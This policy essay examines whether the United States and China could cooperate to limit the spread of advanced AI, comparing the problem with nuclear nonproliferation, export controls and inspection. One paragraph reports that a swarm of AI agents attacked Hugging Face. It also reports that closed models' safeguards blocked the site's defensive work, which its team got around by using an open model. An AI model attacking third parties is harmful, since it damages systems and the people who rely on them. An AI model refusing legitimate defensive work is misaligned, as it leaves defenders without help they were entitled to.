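The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, proposes something far more ambitious, a treaty to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until it can be made safe. Its researchers think that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the treaty's full text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and say it could take decades to make such a system safe.

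Under this plan, the United States and China would have to stop everyone else as well as themselves, because third parties could catch up quickly. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would reach its level in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

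Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Other countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would, if necessary, disrupt an AI project that continued. This resembles the mixture of consent and coercion in Coe and Vaynman's theory. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join willingly once they understand the danger, leaving only a few to coerce.

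The limits on training depend on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The draft also bans any group of more than 16 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column of the table, a rough calculation added here for illustration, assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, 16 chips would need 10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week, to reach the lower limit.

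| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor the training | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than two years |

Someone with the largest permitted cluster would therefore need about two years to break the ban in secret, but only a week to pass the threshold above which the coalition is supposed to monitor training. The coalition would have to rely on sources such as whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to catch the smaller violations. The upper limit is strict even by the standards of 2025, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times as many as the draft allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with that much computation.

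Better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computation, so the draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the rules harder to verify. Scher and colleagues thought their limits would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but warned that further progress could make them less so. They also acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist and that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement.

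MIRI's draft also adds export controls on AI chips and on what factories need to make them, to keep the technology from spreading. It cites as a precedent Article I of the NPT, in which nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass on the bomb. The precedent supports only part of the agreement, because Article I left the nuclear powers free to keep their weapons and build more, which was one reason both superpowers could accept it. The draft would require the United States and China to give up the next and most valuable stage of the technology. In that respect it is closer to the failed American disarmament plan of 1946.

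In 2024 the United States and China agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue*, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, wants to extend this understanding to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and to bring it into the United Nations. Two rivals would settle a rule first and then take it to other states, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1960s, but this smaller agreement would not require any state to give up a technology.

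The proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" borrows the NPT's name, but its purpose is nearly the opposite because it would limit China. It is more like CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their restrictions on technology sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom and the NPT were both meant to keep a technology from spreading, but only the NPT needed the help of the Soviet Union, which co-wrote it and was CoCom's target. An agreement against China would therefore be little evidence of whether superpowers can collude over AI, and it might make China less willing to try.

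MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the United States and China should aim for a modest technical exchange rather than any arms-control deal. So far the two governments have moved in roughly that direction.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Knight and Singer say it went badly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. The two governments reached the understanding on nuclear weapons later that year but did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

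They resumed when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a television interview that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also described the planned talks as "aimed at halting proliferation" of such models to non-state actors. Hendrycks's plan and the Brookings essays have the same aim, which Bessent described in the language of the NPT.

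Bessent said Washington would rely on "US best practices, US values" and "then roll those out to the world", according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*. In the 1960s the superpowers also presented other countries with a finished text, but they had written it together. The same week as Bessent's remarks, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, who was not speaking for her government, wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defined alone. Her first condition for cooperation was reciprocity, for example in reporting safety incidents and exchanging methods of evaluating models.

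The governments themselves put much less in writing. The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments. His statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), does not mention non-state actors or proliferation.

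The September summit in Washington produced the first written commitments. Before the summit, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of possible threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. President Xi's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published a list of results.

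The American and Chinese clauses on AI are almost identical. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American clause, which sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House announced that both countries had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), still uses "AI".

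On paper, the channel puts one of Chan's three suggestions into practice. Neither text includes the other two, common safeguards and information about people who misuse models, or repeats the idea of early warnings. The channel's purpose is also unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the governments have not said which incidents would be serious enough to use it for, or what they would tell each other. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That is a closer comparison than the NPT, because a hotline helps two rivals avoid a war caused by misunderstanding and requires nothing of other countries.

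Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view and does not record an agreement. The next day, Bessent said that both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that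 does not appear in the Chinese account.

If Bessent's description is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding limits what the two armed forces may do with AI but not who may have it. In May he had talked about keeping powerful models from non-state actors. In November, as AsiaOne reported, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. Trump told the Shenzhen meeting he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition would make it difficult to extend any common practices to the rest of the world.

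None of these official texts commits either country to withhold chips, model weights or access to AI services from any third party, and none includes Bessent's protocol against non-state actors. The two governments were much more direct about nuclear weapons. The White House reported in May that both presidents had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed their goal of removing North Korea's. Both governments' September lists, which include the clause on AI, name Iran again. The two countries could have a private understanding about AI, just as the United States and the Soviet Union left part of their 1966 bargain out of the treaty. But by 1966 the superpowers had also spent more than a year exchanging public drafts of what other countries would have to give up, and Washington and Beijing have published nothing similar on AI.

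## Do the conditions that made nuclear collusion work hold for AI?

### Who loses when others get advanced AI

Each superpower lost something when another state, even an ally, got the bomb. With AI, the clearest shared loss comes from misuse by criminals and terrorists. China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, partly because of the danger of AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). According to the Chinese account of the September summit, the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

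Washington has similar fears. In June it asked Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, though it later lifted the restriction. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports both episodes. Each government has therefore considered keeping its best AI from foreigners, but each did so alone, with the other superpower in mind as well as criminals.

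One of the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved an American company's AI, not a third party's. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked it, so it used an open Chinese model instead. This is a good argument against treating every spread of strong AI as a loss, because here access to a strong model made a third party safer.

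Allies and customers are a harder case. While announcing a new restriction, the US export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that the United States wants to promote "the global adoption of American technology" (BIS 2026). China wants customers too. Both governments are in roughly the same position as the superpowers in the 1950s, when each still saw advantages in better-armed clients.

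France and China changed that by getting the bomb and then defying their patrons. The AI equivalent might be a customer that builds its own system from a patron's chips or published models and uses it to attack a rival's power grid. The rival then blames the patron. No such case is publicly known. Such an attack would be easier with a published model, because a patron can cut off online access, as Washington briefly did in June, but cannot take back a model that has already been downloaded.

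### Who controls the supply

The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated than the supply of nuclear reactors was in the 1970s, when the superpowers had trouble restraining a handful of exporters. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading chips, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest circuits. American export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

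This gives Washington a great deal of control and Beijing very little. For now, the United States can keep the best chips from a third country without China's help. It would need that help if Chinese factories began exporting comparable chips in quantity. Beijing seems to be preparing for something like this, since its October proposal would also restrict several chip-design technologies.

The supply of AI models is closer to the nuclear case, because the strongest ones come from the United States and China. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that an independent ranking in July 2026 put Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, third behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A joint ban on exporting such models would cover most of the supply.

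But private companies make them, and companies have already helped to defeat one attempt at worldwide control. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide chip licensing system and controlled exports of some model weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026, including the category for model weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Gheorghe's market theory predicts this kind of trouble from suppliers, though the suppliers she considered were mostly states. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the new US–China alert system also leaves out the private sector, and that companies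 on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage.

### Can anyone keep a model from spreading?

Plutonium is difficult to make, and a seller who ships some has less left, whereas a model's weights are a file that anyone can copy. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download in a little over six hours. Running the model is harder, because just holding the weights in memory would take 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips would be worth about $1.1 million at 2025 prices, though a user could also rent them. Controlling chips therefore still limits how many people can use a large published model, and how heavily, but it would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group from running one.

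Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026. According to Xinhua, a state news agency, Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, the largest share of any country. Xinhua presents open models as a way for poorer countries to close an "intelligence gap". Moonshot also had a commercial motive. Three days after K3's launch, it had to stop taking new subscribers because it had run short of computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) points out that publishing a model lets other organisations run it on their own machines. American chip controls may therefore have given Chinese companies another reason to publish.

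Open-weight models are the hardest test for any AI version of nuclear collusion. Neither superpower was giving away bombs in the 1960s, but Chinese companies now give away some of their best models with their government's encouragement. President Xi said in July that countries should encourage open source but also keep AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Also in July, officials were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

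The October proposal gave Beijing the means to impose such limits. It could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, which would include K3. However, it exempts online access and anything already public, and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) celebrated it as the largest open model in the world, so it must be well above the proposed threshold. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the policy as a signal that Beijing could stop the outflow of models but is not doing so now.

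DeepSeek has since set its own limits. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a 3 December policy under which the company will assess each new model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control.

| How the new model compares in an area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Weaker than the best open model | Standard procedures |
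| At least as strong as the best open model, weaker than the leading closed ones | Measures to reduce the risk, tests without the online safety filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| As strong as the leading closed models, or stronger | Committee approval and an analysis showing a safety margin below critical thresholds |

The tests without filters matter because the filters stay on DeepSeek's servers when someone downloads the weights. But the thresholds are relative to competitors' models, so whenever a competitor publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's standard procedures allow it to publish a more dangerous one too. Only a fixed limit shared by several developers would prevent this.

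A developer that publishes nothing can still lose some of its advantage through distillation. Without needing the weights, a competitor can open ordinary accounts, ask the model many questions, and train its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of this kind and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the charge "groundless". Companies in third countries could use the same method on American or Chinese models, and they would need only the online access that Beijing's proposal exempts.

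The best argument for trying to exclude others anyway is that delay has some value. If open models reach a given level of capability several months after closed ones, companies with early access to the closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses in their software before criminals have equally good tools. Delay helps less against biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make one does not become safer when a better model appears.

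### Can Washington's target also be its partner?

The Soviet Union co-wrote the NPT while under CoCom's export restrictions, so export controls don't necessarily rule out cooperation with the country they target. But the Soviet Union already made its own bombs, and the two nuclear powers could agree to deny others something they both had. The United States, by contrast, is trying to deny China the chips that an AI agreement would probably cover.

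The newest restriction took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been using foreign data centres to rent chips they could not buy. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence.

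Since January, Washington has considered some sales of advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September.

That suggests a possible bargain, in which the United States sells China more chips and China restrains the release of its most dangerous models. But chips are what Washington most wants to withhold. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants both countries to cooperate on safety, but he also wrote in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, says that China sees this "zero sum" attitude as the main problem, though he expects some cooperation on common interests.

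A Chinese official might also suspect that Washington would use a nonproliferation agreement to preserve its lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study is one of 43 reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), attribute the failure of the 1946 American plan to the same suspicion among the Soviets. They argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and they doubt that a broad AI agreement will come before the major powers agree on what "AI stability" would mean.

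This is close to Nuti's argument about parity, though the Soviet arsenal was still far smaller than the American one in 1966. By analogy, China may not need as many chips as the United States, only enough AI that each country has good reason to fear the other's. It is hard to say whether they have reached that point. Their AI systems are close in ability, but this could make agreement harder, because each country may still hope to win. Hatz also cites a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

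### What the others would get, and what they would object to

Sweden could forgo nuclear weapons if West Germany did too. Governments have less reason to forgo AI, because hospitals and factories benefit from a good model whether or not a neighboring country has one. If a US–China agreement restricted general-purpose models, the two countries might find few states willing to abstain and have to coerce a great many others.

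The two powers could offer other states something in return for cooperating. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a plan in which member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and withhold chips from states that stayed out. The plan would work better if its members were the only source of strong AI. A state that stayed out could use a free Chinese model, so by Verdier's reasoning the reward for joining or the penalty for refusing would have to be larger.

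It is easier to imagine governments consenting to a narrow rule. Amodei told the Security Council that governments should begin with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A government that agreed to such a ban would give up almost nothing it wanted.

Some governments already object to controls on AI much as India objected to the NPT. Pakistan warned the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Hatz's review, Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that a "club" of advanced states could deepen global inequality.

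China called the NPT a hoax before joining it, and now has support among countries that fear a similar monopoly in AI. It would risk losing that support by joining the United States in restricting those countries. That risk need not rule out cooperation, since the Soviet Union also courted the non-aligned states and still helped write a treaty that many of them resented. But free AI models are a large part of what China has to offer, whereas the Soviet Union was not offering the non-aligned states nuclear weapons.

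The November rule shows how third countries fare when one power acts alone. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because Washington fears buyers there will pass them on to China. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt. None of the five countries negotiated these terms, and the rule gives them nothing in return.

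### What inspectors could see

The superpowers could see much of what they needed to from a distance, as they did with the South African test site. Agreement is much harder when states need inspectors on the ground. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival could use the information against it.

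Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, *t* the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, *S* the benefit of having a deal, *G* the gain from cheating successfully and *k* the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future benefits, the deal deters cheating if

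[λ + *t*(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is what a state that cheats can expect to lose, since the deal ends if the attempt succeeds or is caught, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.2, *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. Inspectors then need at least a 37.5 per cent chance of catching an attempt. If faster technology raises λ to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the required chance rises to about 71 per cent. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access to give inspectors a 30 per cent chance, no deal is possible in either case.

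In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived there, and the United States was trying to overthrow him, so inspections could also have revealed information that put him at risk. The United States and the Soviet Union had found a way around a similar problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. At one factory, inspectors used a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

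Data centres look more like the palaces. The same building may hold a company's unreleased model, its customers' data and military work. An inspector with access to the model's weights could copy the whole model. AI is also hard to separate from ordinary business, so under Coe and Vaynman's theory inspections must be more intrusive.

Policing third parties avoids part of this problem. The NPT requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons, so neither superpower had to open its weapons laboratories to the other. An AI agreement could also limit inspections to third countries, but those inspections could still expose the two powers' secrets. Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, so an inspection in Malaysia could reveal a Chinese model to the United States. Each power would also want to know that the other was not secretly giving models to its friends. Everyone can see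 when a company publishes its weights, but a private transfer would be very difficult to detect without access to the developer's systems.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is more optimistic, at least about rules on training models with thousands of specialised chips. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, though a weaker early one repeatedly missed secret facilities, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite it. He argues that, with enough preparation, the problems of AI verification would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame. Engineers would first have to develop ways to check a chip without revealing the data on it. Governments could begin with a limited system and extend it later, as they did with nuclear safeguards.

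Tracking chips could show that a shipment had gone to the wrong country or that a large number had collected at an undeclared site. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to a second-hand summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). But tracking a chip does not reveal who is using it. A customer in China can rent a chip that stays in Malaysia, so the November rule depends on what exporters know about a data centre's customers. Tracking also would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights or was distilling the model through an ordinary account.
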